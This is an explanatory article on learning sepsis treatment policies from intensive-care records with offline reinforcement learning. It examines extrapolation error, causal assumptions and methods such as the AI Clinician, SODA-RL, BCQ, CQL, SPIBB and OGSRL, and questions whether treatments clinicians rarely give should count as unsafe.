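# Learning treatment from clinicians' records: the assumption that observed practice is safe, and where it fails

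## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a rule for sequential decisions from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. In medicine, the records are hospital charts, and the rule proposes a treatment based on the patient's condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the kind behind game-playing programs, learns by trying a move, getting a result and adjusting. Experimenting on patients this way would be unacceptable, so researchers use records of how clinicians treated thousands of people, and how those people fared, to compute a rule that might do better.

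Clinicians decided which treatments the records would contain, and they rarely gave some treatments to certain patients. Many methods therefore forbid or penalise those treatments for those patients. Some researchers defend this on the ground that clinicians avoid what is unsafe, but this is a medical claim that can be wrong.

### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis remains the leading cause of death in intensive care and in hospitals, according to *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians treat the infection with antibiotics. They also have to keep the patient's blood pressure up, mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels.

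According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional approach is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they bring no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and start vasopressors if the shock persists. Patients whose blood pressure cannot be maintained with fluids alone have septic shock, and over 40% of them die in hospital. Experts still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, and practice varies a great deal. This variation is useful for a learning algorithm because similar patients received different treatments.

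So that an algorithm can learn from the records, researchers usually divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The *state* is the patient's recorded age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results in a step. The *action* is the treatment the patient got in that step. Researchers usually sort doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The levels below come from the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. For each treatment, the four non-zero levels are quartiles of the doses that clinicians actually gave.

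| Level | Fluids (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The *reward* is the number that scores the result. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no reward before then. Intermediate results, such as good blood pressure, could be rewarded instead, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that an algorithm with that reward might raise vasopressor doses to levels that cause long-term harm.

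A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the set of probabilities with which clinicians chose their actions. Nobody wrote these down, so researchers must estimate them from the charts. The *learned policy* is the rule the algorithm proposes. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward per patient if clinicians followed it. With the rewards above and no discount for delay, a policy under which 70% of patients survive has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

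No hospital could have enough patients to cover every possible course of treatment, because 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps over 72 hours make more than 10²⁵ sequences. The algorithms therefore assume the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. If that holds, the algorithm can join the first day of one patient to the second day of another who was in the same state at that point, and so assess a course of treatment that no single patient received.

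### Q-learning and the actions nobody tried

The central quantity is Q(s, a), the expected total reward when a patient in state s gets action a and a given policy governs everything afterwards. Anyone who knew Q for the best policy would have solved the problem, since the best treatment in each state is the action with the highest Q. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) set out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, starts with arbitrary estimates of Q and corrects them with one recorded step at a time:

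Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this equation, r is the reward in that step and s′ is the state the patient reached. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a later reward count for slightly less than an immediate one. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the value of the best next action.

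But "best" here means best according to the current estimates. Suppose that in some state 70% of patients survive whatever the clinician does, so every action's true worth is 40, and that clinicians chose five of the 25 actions only three times each. For any one of the five, the chance that all three patients survived is 0.7³, about 34%, and its estimated worth would then be 100. The chance that at least one of the five has an estimate of 100 is about 88%, in which case the maximum selects such an action.

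The problem is worse for an action that no patient received. If the algorithm stores its estimates in a table, the entry for that action keeps the initial value the programmer chose. If it uses a neural network, the network extrapolates from other cases. Among many such estimates, some will be far too high, and taking the maximum selects those too.

The error then spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, the update target at the preceding step is 99 when it should be about 40. This raises the estimated value of the action taken there, even if clinicians took that action thousands of times and the records of its immediate effects are excellent. The inflated estimate then raises the target for the step before that. Averaging over the different states that patients reach dilutes the error, but discounting barely reduces it, since a factor of 0.99 per step still leaves 84% of it after 17 steps.

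A learner that can act corrects an overestimate by trying the action, getting a worse result than predicted, and lowering the estimate. Offline, the learner cannot try the action, so the estimate stays high. Researchers call this mistake *extrapolation error*. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy requires every state-action pair to keep occurring indefinitely, which a fixed set of charts cannot provide. Riachi and colleagues report that Fujimoto and colleagues found extrapolation error even in data from an optimal policy. Good decisions in the records do not help if the records lack bad ones for comparison.

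Q-learning has partial remedies. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes a sepsis model that used a "double" Q-network, which chooses the next action with one set of estimates and scores it with another. This reduces overestimates that arise by chance, but it adds no information about actions that no clinician took, so the estimates for those actions are still guesses.

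Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis model for which the missing comparison mattered clinically. Raghu and colleagues had trained the model with a reward that penalised high organ-failure scores, and the learned policy advised less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu's team attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues argued instead that the severely ill patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and that their rewards were low because they were so ill. The records included no severely ill patients whom clinicians had left untreated, so the algorithm could not learn that withholding treatment was worse.

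### What the records would have to satisfy

The problems described so far involve missing data. Records can also be misleading about common actions. Explaining how requires a few terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates effects from associations.

A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they did not get. If a woman received fluids and survived, her chart cannot show whether she would have survived on vasopressors alone. Every claim that a learned policy beats clinicians is about counterfactual outcomes, averaged over many patients.

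*Support* is the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy produces with non-zero probability. If clinicians never withhold vasopressors from patients in a certain state, withholding them in that state lies outside the support, and any estimate of its value comes from the model's assumptions.

*Positivity* requires that every action the evaluated policy would take in a given state had a non-zero chance of being given to patients in that state. On the same records, it may hold for a policy that changes doses slightly but fail for one that never uses vasopressors.

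*Confounding* arises when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In the standard sepsis example, given by Gottesman and colleagues, severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, because they were sicker. An analysis that ignores severity will wrongly attribute their worse outcomes to the fluids. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication* when the common cause is the clinician's reason for treating. A *hidden confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome that is missing from the records, such as a clinician's impression at the bedside.

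A causal conclusion from records needs three conditions, which Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, lists as consistency, positivity and sequential exchangeability. The last is the technical name for the absence of hidden confounding at every step. *Consistency* means that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that the treatment, as the policy defines it, would have produced. For a single decision, write Y(a) for the outcome a patient would have under action a, and Y for the recorded outcome. The argument then takes one line:

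E[Y(a) | S = s] = E[Y(a) | S = s, A = a] = E[Y | S = s, A = a]

The left side is the quantity we want, the average outcome if everyone in state s got action a. The first equality requires that there be no hidden confounding, so that the patients who got a had the same prospects under a as everyone else in that state. The second requires consistency. Positivity ensures that some patients in state s got a, so there are outcomes to average on the right side. For a sequence of decisions, the same argument must hold at each step, given everything that happened before.

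Researchers can use the data to check only the positivity assumption, and only partly, by counting how often clinicians took each action in each state. A count of zero may be due to chance, and even when the count is high, clinicians may never give the action to some patients in that state. For example, they may give large volumes of fluid to everyone except those with heart failure.

Consistency depends on what a chart entry stands for. Zhao points out that a recorded action may be an order rather than a delivered dose. Coding can also group different treatments together. In the AI Clinician, "fluids" covers salt solutions, colloids and blood products, and the top level includes everything above 530 mL. Two patients with the same recorded action may therefore have had quite different treatments, and we cannot tell this from their recorded outcomes.

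Hidden confounding cannot be tested for directly, because the test would need the missing variable. Adding more patients does not help if their charts also leave out the bedside impression. The Markov property is a modelling assumption, and Zhao warns against taking it as proof that an analysis has dealt with confounding.

### The AI Clinician

The 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues became the template for much later work. They built their system on 17,083 admissions with sepsis to five intensive care units at one Boston teaching hospital, using MIMIC-III, a research database that covers 2001 to 2012. They recorded 48 variables per patient in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the patients' conditions into 750 states. They then used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action led from one state to another.

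With those counts as a model of the disease, they computed the best policy by *policy iteration*, which alternates between working out the value of a policy and switching each state to the action with the highest estimated value. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) is one of the studies that have instead run Q-learning on almost the same set-up, in its case with records from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. Both methods pick the action with the highest estimate, so too little data can lead both to choose the wrong action. The policy-iteration study had little data for its 18,750 pairs of states and actions (750 states and 25 actions). Its training set of some 13,700 patients, with about 14 steps each, would have covered every pair about ten times if clinicians had spread their choices evenly, but their choices were uneven, so some pairs had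 fewer examples.

The team therefore allowed only actions that clinicians took frequently and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. In the methods section, they describe this as a way to make the model safer in a setting where a bad policy could harm people. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) repeated the point in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and added that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken it 5% of the time or less. An even spread over 25 actions would give each 4%, so the restriction removed extremely rare actions but left many unusual ones. The researchers also argue in the reply that such algorithms may point to treatments that are "new or infrequent", which is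 hard to reconcile with a rule against rare choices.

The team's main claim was that the learned policy had a reliably higher value than the clinicians' own. They built 500 versions, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American intensive care units, with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. They estimated its value by reweighting patients according to how well their treatment agreed with the policy. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the learned policy. The learned policy would have given less fluid on average than clinicians did, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations.

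The estimate of 84.5 is much more likely to be too high than to show that the AI Clinician could prevent nearly all deaths. In the paper's formula, the +100 for a survivor arrives at the last step and loses 1% for each step before it, so it is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, over a full 72-hour record, and about 88 over 14 steps. A policy would therefore score close to 84.5 if hardly anyone died, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The finding about matching doses may also be confounded, since patients whose doses strayed far from the recommendation may have been harder to treat for reasons that the 48 variables missed. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use on patients, and asked for prospective testing.

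Reinforcement learning for healthcare is now a large field. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) reviews 246 articles, most of them published since 2020. Very little of this work has reached patients. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 reinforcement learning studies found in a search that ran to June 2024, and none had put its model into the clinical workflow. In September 2026, Zhao still described prospective evaluations as scarce.

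## How algorithms turn missing actions into forbidden ones

The AI Clinician paper removed actions that clinicians rarely took, and gave safety as the reason. Many later methods do the same, and the argument for it usually conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The *no-evidence claim* is that the records cannot show what an action would do to patients who never or rarely got it. This statistical claim follows from the failure of positivity.

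The *good-reasons claim* is that clinicians avoid the action because it would harm those patients. This is a claim about what clinicians know and why they act. The action may instead be missing for a more ordinary reason, such as the hospital not stocking the drug.

The *safe-practice claim* is that the treatments clinicians do give regularly are acceptably safe, which depends on how patients fare under ordinary care.

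None of these claims implies another. If no patient in a given state ever got a certain drug, the records can't show whether the drug is excellent or lethal for such patients. Clinicians can also be right to avoid one drug and wrong about the one they use instead. If a researcher only wants a trustworthy estimate of a policy's value, the no-evidence claim is enough to justify restricting the policy. Calling the excluded actions dangerous also requires the good-reasons claim, and calling the resulting policy safe requires the safe-practice claim.

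### SODA-RL and the word "dangerous"

Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020) set out the argument more openly than most in *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*. They wanted to offer clinicians several distinct ways of treating dangerously low blood pressure, because they thought that records often cannot identify a single best one. They divided 10,142 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III into hourly steps and grouped fluid and vasopressor treatments into 20 combined actions. To estimate how often clinicians chose each action in a given state (the behaviour policy), they counted the actions taken in the 100 most similar recorded states. They then trained four policies at once to stay close to clinicians' practice while differing from one another. A filter, called a *mask*, kept each policy from using any action that clinicians had taken in too few of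 those 100 states.

Futoma and colleagues call the masked actions dangerous, which they define as "unknown or rarely performed". They argue that if clinicians choose among reasonable options most of the time, they probably have a good reason for not choosing the others. They add that even if there is no such reason, the data could not show what a never-tried treatment would do.

The good-reasons claim, which opens the argument, does not follow from its premise. A clinician who always orders the first of two equally good drugs makes a reasonable choice every time but has no reason to avoid the second. The fallback, the no-evidence claim, is sound, but it only supports describing the effects of missing actions as unknown. Those actions may be harmless or better than anything in the records. The no-evidence claim therefore justifies masking them, but not the name Futoma and colleagues give them.

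They also write that clinicians "very rarely make unsafe actions". Even if that is true, it does not follow that rare actions are unsafe. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 recorded treatments were unusual, and that 100 of those 1,000 were unsafe, while all the usual treatments were safe. A mask that removed every unusual treatment would remove 900 safe treatments along with the 100 unsafe ones.

Futoma and colleagues argue that variation among clinicians in the actions the mask permits is likely to be safe, because clinicians tend to treat conservatively to avoid causing harm. They conclude that policies drawn from that variation should be safe, or at least as safe as current practice. Even the weaker claim can fail with perfect records. If 70% of patients survive on one permitted treatment and 77% on another, and clinicians use both, a policy that gives everyone the first does worse than the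 clinicians did. SODA-RL's training does not prevent this, because it does not use rewards. Futoma and colleagues estimate the value of each policy afterwards.

Those estimates were slightly below current practice. The reward measured how well blood pressure held up, and the clinicians averaged 37.90 on the test set. The full method's policies averaged 34.25 or 35.43, depending on how the researchers measured closeness to the clinicians. Futoma and colleagues describe this as roughly the same as the clinicians' average, which is fair given the noise, but it is not evidence of extra safety.

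The results strongly support the mask on statistical grounds. Futoma and colleagues kept a policy only if its *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate, was at least 50. This number shrinks as a policy moves away from what clinicians did. They tried four policies in each of seven training set-ups with the mask and seven without it. With the mask, 22 of the 28 policies passed, compared with two of 28 without it.

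Those two policies had the highest estimated value in the comparison, 41.74. Futoma and colleagues still count them as failures because they gave masked actions more than a 1% probability about 29,000 times. The researchers describe these actions as "never before seen" for similar patients, but the mask also removed actions that one to three of the 100 neighbours had received. This count is the only measure of safety, and a masked policy scores zero on it by construction. The experiment did not and could not measure harm from masked actions.

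Futoma and colleagues propose that experts next start with the patients' charts and perhaps go on to a trial. They admit that their recorded variables probably don't include everything a clinician acts on.

### What happens without a restriction

The best argument for restricting a learner is the treatment it recommends without restrictions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 actions and a single final reward based on whether the patient survived. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with very high SOFA scores. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, and a high total means that several organs are failing.

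Gottesman and colleagues note that this makes little clinical sense. The cause, as with Raghu's sepsis model, was a lack of comparable untreated patients.

Suppose 60% of patients in a given clinical state die under aggressive treatment, and the records include no untreated patients in that state. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, aggressive treatment is worth −20. If every entry in the algorithm's table of estimates starts at 0, the entry for "no treatment" is still 0 at the end of training, so no treatment ranks higher. An untried action will win in this way in any state where more than half of the patients die, so the error affects the sickest patients.

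Any of the restrictions described below would have stopped this recommendation. The good-reasons claim is also true here, since clinicians treat failing organs because they expect patients to die otherwise. But Gottesman and colleagues used medical knowledge to recognise the error. From the records alone, they could not have told whether withholding treatment from the sickest patients was a mistake or a better treatment that no one had thought of.

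Their other example shows the risk of restricting a learner's options too much. They trained a learner that controlled only whether to intubate a patient, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. A mask could cause the same problem if it removed a treatment the patient needed, because the learner would then choose the closest treatment still permitted.

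### Four rules applied to one state

Researchers call an action *out-of-distribution* when the records rarely or never contain it for patients in that state. They have several ways to keep a learning algorithm away from such actions, and the differences are easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose 200 recorded patients are in the same state at their last treatment step, so the value of an action is the average final reward among the patients who received it. No drug was given to 120 of them, and 84 survived. Another 78 got a low dose, and 60 survived. Two got a high dose, and both survived. Nobody got a fourth option, say a different drug, but a neural network has extrapolated its value from other states.

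| Action | Patients | Share of patients | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 120 | 60% | 40 |
| Low dose | 78 | 39% | 54 |
| High dose | 2 | 1% | 100 |
| Fourth option | 0 | 0% | 70 (a guess) |

Plain Q-learning recommends the high dose based on two survivors. Without the high dose on the list, it would recommend the fourth option, for which there is no evidence.

**The probability threshold.** SODA-RL's mask multiplies the policy's probability for each action by 1 or 0 and rescales what remains:

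π_masked(a | s) ∝ 1[ π_b(a | s) > ε ] · π(a | s)

Here π_b is the estimated behaviour policy and ε is the threshold, for which Futoma and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Suppose the learner initially assigns 20% to no drug, 30% to the low dose, 40% to the high dose and 10% to the fourth option. With ε = 0.03, the high dose and the fourth option drop out, and the rest rescale to 40% no drug and 60% low dose.

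With ε = 0.01, the high dose has a share of exactly 1%. The formula requires a share greater than 1%, which excludes it. Yet Futoma and colleagues also describe this setting as allowing actions seen in *at least* 1 of the 100 nearest neighbours. Under that description the high dose is allowed and becomes the policy's most likely choice, at 44%. Whether an action counts as dangerous can thus depend on the difference between "greater than" and "at least". The fourth option is excluded at every setting.

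**Batch-constrained Q-learning.** Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, in 2019 as a remedy for extrapolation error. The original version, for continuous doses, trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data and picks the best of its suggestions. The version for a fixed list of actions compares each action with the most common one:

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a), among those with π_b(a | s) / max π_b(a′ | s) > τ

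The same restriction applies to the maximum inside the Q-learning update, so an overestimate of a rare action's value cannot spread back to earlier steps. With τ set to 0.3, a common choice, the low dose passes with a ratio of 0.39/0.60 = 0.65. The high dose fails at 0.01/0.60, or about 0.017, and the fourth option fails at 0. BCQ recommends the low dose.

Because the test is relative, BCQ is stricter when clinicians agree more. If they had chosen 25 actions equally often, each would have a share of 4% and a ratio of 1, and all would pass. If they had chosen one action for 180 patients and another for 20, the second would have a ratio of 0.11 and fail, although 20 patients are much better evidence than two.

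**Conservative Q-learning.** Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning, or CQL, in 2020. It forbids nothing. It lowers the estimated value of actions for which there is little data, an approach that researchers call *pessimism*. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

λ · E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Σ_a π_b(a | s) Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E_(s,a)[ (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))² ]

The right-hand term is the ordinary one. It pulls each estimate towards its target y, which here is the average recorded reward. The left-hand term, weighted by λ, pushes down whichever estimates are high and pushes up the estimates of actions that clinicians took. For a table of estimates, calculus gives the point where the two balance:

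Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − λ · ( p(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1 )

where p(a | s) is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions, and so is larger for actions that look good. Dividing by π_b makes the penalty severe for a rare action that looks good. For the high dose, the division multiplies it by 100.

We solve this for the example with the rewards divided by 100, which keeps the exponentials manageable, and then convert the values back to the original units. With λ = 0.1, the values are 43 for no drug, 53 for the low dose and −49 for the high dose, so CQL recommends the low dose. With λ = 0.01, they are 41, 54 and 64, so CQL recommends the high dose on the evidence of two patients. The fourth option has no recorded reward to pull its estimate back up, so in a table the estimate keeps falling for as long as training runs. In a neural network, the shared weights eventually stop the fall.

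A treatment would score −49 if about three in four patients who got it died. The high dose got this score because there was little data on it, and both patients who received it survived. But the score is on the same scale as an estimate of deaths, so someone reading the table without knowing how CQL works would think the high dose was deadly.

**Falling back on the behaviour policy.** Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, in 2019. It uses the count N(s, a) of patients in the state who got the action:

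if N(s, a) < N_min, then π(a | s) = π_b(a | s)

The learner copies the clinicians wherever the count is too low, and moves all the remaining probability to the best of the well-documented actions. With N_min = 10, it gives the high dose to 1% of patients, as clinicians did, and the low dose to the other 99%. No patients get the fourth option. Of the four rules, only this one still allows the high dose at these settings.

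The "safe" in SPIBB's name refers to a guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy's average value is not much lower than the behaviour policy's. The guarantee does not establish that any particular action is safe. The original version also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, whereas hospital researchers have to estimate it.

| Rule | High dose (2 of 200) | Fourth option (0 of 200) | Resulting policy |
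| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Q-learning | Recommended | Next in line | High dose |
| SODA-RL mask, ε = 0.03 | Barred | Barred | No drug or low dose |
| BCQ, τ = 0.3 | Barred | Barred | Low dose |
| CQL, λ = 0.1 | Value cut from 100 to −49 | Value keeps falling | Low dose |
| SPIBB, N_min = 10 | Given to 1%, as before | Given to none, as before | Low dose for 99% |

If both high-dose patients had died, the SODA-RL mask, BCQ and SPIBB would have handled the high dose the same way, because their tests use only how often clinicians gave it. The SODA-RL mask would permit "no drug" even if all 120 patients who got none had died. BCQ, CQL and SPIBB would at least steer away from "no drug" in that case, because they use outcomes to choose among the actions that are common enough.

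As statistical methods, all four rest on the claim that the records contain little or no evidence about actions clinicians rarely or never took, and they handle that lack of evidence sensibly. But they cannot distinguish an action that is rare because clinicians rightly feared it from one that is rare for other reasons.

### Learning a safety cost from clinicians' behaviour

A different approach gives the learner an explicit measure of risk. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a cost c for each step and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose total cost stays under a limit κ:

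maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ κ

Someone has to specify the cost function, which is hard to do well for every kind of patient. *Inverse* constrained learning tries to infer it from experts' behaviour, assuming that they were obeying constraints they never stated.

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) applied this to sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They were worried because an existing learner, DDPG, recommended very high vasopressor doses far more often than clinicians gave them and changed doses abruptly.

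To learn what experts avoid, one needs examples of what they avoid, and the records contain few. Fang and colleagues generate them. They train a model on the clinicians' records to predict the next treatment, the next state and the reward, all from the patient's history. They then start this model from recorded patients and set its target reward very high. The model produces invented courses of treatment, ten steps long, which Fang and colleagues label "violating". A second network, the cost function C, learns to tell the two sets apart. Its training pushes this quantity up:

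E[ log C(generated course) ] − E[ log C(clinicians' course) ]

The cost thus becomes high for the invented courses and low for the recorded ones. Finally, a learner looks for a policy with high reward and low cost.

The method makes a medical claim when it applies this label. Fang and colleagues reason that a learner seeking more reward than experts obtain may break constraints to get it. That can happen, and DDPG's doses are a plausible case. But a course of treatment that was better than the clinicians' would also have a higher expected reward, so it would get the same label. Nobody checked whether any generated course would harm a patient. The cost function learns to separate what clinicians did from what a model produced, and treating that as a difference in safety depends on the good-reasons claim.

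Fang and colleagues then counted how often each policy recommended a high dose or a large change between steps. They cite research that puts the typical dose at 0.1 to 0.2 µg per kg per minute and links doses above 0.75 to higher mortality.

| Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Clinicians | DDPG | CDT with hand-written cost | CDT with learned cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
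| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose recommended | not given | not given | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Fang and colleagues combined each cost with a learner called CDT. With the hand-written cost, CDT avoided high doses by never giving the drug at all, which they rightly call too conservative. With the learned cost, which they present as the sensible middle way, its highest dose for any patient was 0.11, near the bottom of the range they call typical. In the AI Clinician's records, half of all non-zero vasopressor doses were above 0.22. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 would give patients in severe shock a fraction of what they now get, which looks much like the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues took as a sign that something had gone wrong.

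In the clinicians' column, Fang and colleagues count 2.27% of doses as unsafe, yet they use the clinicians' courses of treatment as examples of safe behaviour. If those doses were unsafe, the assumption that observed practice is safe fails in their own data, but if very sick patients needed them, the table counts necessary treatment as unsafe. We can't tell which is true from the link between high doses and mortality, because doctors give high doses to patients who are already close to death.

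Fang and colleagues' main measure of success has the same weakness. They take equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, rank them by how closely the policy's dose matches the dose given, and report the share of survivors in the closest half. A policy that matched at random would score 50%. On fluids and vasopressors together, DDPG scored 51.15% and CDT with the learned cost scored 60.00%, and they report the 8.85-point difference as their improvement. CDT with no cost scored 58.90%, so 7.75 of those points came from the change of learner and 1.10 from the learned cost. With a constrained version of BCQ as the learner, a cost written by a language model scored 57.88%, higher than the learned cost at 54.49%.

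A policy can also score well on this measure just by giving low doses. Survivors tended to be less sick and to need less of the drug, so a policy that gives hardly any will match their doses more closely than those of patients who died. CDT with the hand-written cost never gave a vasopressor, yet it scored 59.85% on the vasopressor version of the measure, compared with 51.45% for DDPG.

As further support, Fang and colleagues report that the learned cost rises with mortality, SOFA scores and lactate, a sign of poor circulation. They infer that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions, but a function that only identified very sick patients would show the same pattern.

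Standard estimates of the policy's value also disagree. Weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients to resemble those the policy would produce, ranked CDT with the learned cost best of ten policies. A doubly robust estimate, which combines reweighting with a model of future reward, ranked it worst, at −3.08, while the others lay between −0.14 and −1.55. There is also some doubt about which policy these figures describe. In the same comparison, its typical distance from the clinicians' vasopressor dose is 1.13, while that of a policy that never gives the drug is 0.32. The two policies' doses differ by at most 0.11, so their distances cannot be that far apart if the units are the same.

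### Keeping the whole course of treatment near the records

BCQ and CQL check actions one at a time. A policy can choose a fairly common action at every step and still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly contain, because no clinician made that series of choices. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with OGSRL, which restricts states as well as actions and adds limits that come from medicine.

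The restriction on states and actions relies on a classifier that they call a guardian. In theory it is a polynomial surface that wraps the recorded state-action pairs as tightly as possible. In the experiments, Yan and colleagues replace it with an estimate of how densely the records cover each region. They set the density threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded pairs falls below it. Write g(s, a) = 1 for a pair outside the guardian's region and 0 for a pair inside. The learner then solves:

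maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c_g and E[ Σ γᵗ c_j(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c̄_j for each medical cost j

The limit c_g controls how often the policy may leave the region. Without discounting, if the expected number of steps outside is at most 0.05, the chance that the policy leaves at all is at most 5%. The medical costs count steps in which oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kg per hour, a sign that the kidneys are getting too little blood.

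These medical limits set OGSRL apart from the methods above. Yan and colleagues include them because the records may contain unsafe treatments, which in effect concedes that the safe-practice claim can fail. Clinical guidelines supply the limits, so the researchers do not have to infer them from how often clinicians did something.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the guardian's region lies inside the true support of the data and the policy stays inside it for a set number of steps. It also proves that, when both hold, the policy meets the medical limits and performs close to the best policy that stays within the data.

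"Safe" in these theorems means that the expected total of each medical cost stays under its limit. In the experiments, the costs cover only oxygen and urine output, so a policy could satisfy the guarantee and still cause heart-rhythm disturbances or cut off the blood supply to a patient's fingers. Because the limit applies to the average over patients, some could still do badly. The proofs also treat the recorded next state as a fair sample of what the treatment does to any patient in the same starting state, an assumption that hidden confounding would undermine.

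The theorem about the guardian's region also contains a mathematical slip. It bounds the chance of failure by exp(−2N²(α_c − α)), where N is the number of recorded pairs and α_c − α is a margin the user sets. The proof in the appendix arrives at exp(−2N(α_c − α)²), the usual form of the inequality it relies on. With a margin of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the published condition requires 13 recorded pairs, and the one in the proof requires about 15,000. MIMIC-III has enough records to meet either, though successive steps of one patient are not independent samples. A small hospital that relied on the published condition would badly underestimate how many records it needs.

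Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with a reward that rises as the SOFA score falls. In an abstract for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians (from 6.32% to 1.38%) and a 51% increase in average reward (from 73.49 to 110.97).

These figures come from simulated patients. Yan and colleagues started from the recorded states of test patients, let the policy choose a treatment, and predicted the next state from the most similar cases in the records. They repeated this until the simulated patient died or the simulation ended. They had also trained the policy in a simulator of the same kind. If such a simulator overestimates the benefit of a treatment, training will steer the policy towards that treatment, and the evaluation will then overstate how well the policy works. The mortality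 reduction of almost four-fifths came from two drugs that hospitals already use, so it is more likely to be an artifact of the simulator than a medical discovery.

The comparison between versions of the method is more informative, since they all share the simulator. Without the guardian, the model-based learner almost never matched clinicians' actions, its average reward was 7.70, and its simulated patients' courses were too unstable to estimate mortality. With the guardian, it matched clinicians 55% of the time and produced the results above. This is good support for the no-evidence claim, because a learner that moves away from the data ends up where its model is unreliable.

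Adding the guardian to CQL raised its estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, and adding it to a variant of CQL raised it from 4.81% to 5.17%, although Yan and colleagues write that guarded methods outperformed their unguarded counterparts on all metrics.

### When "rare" starts to mean "unsafe"

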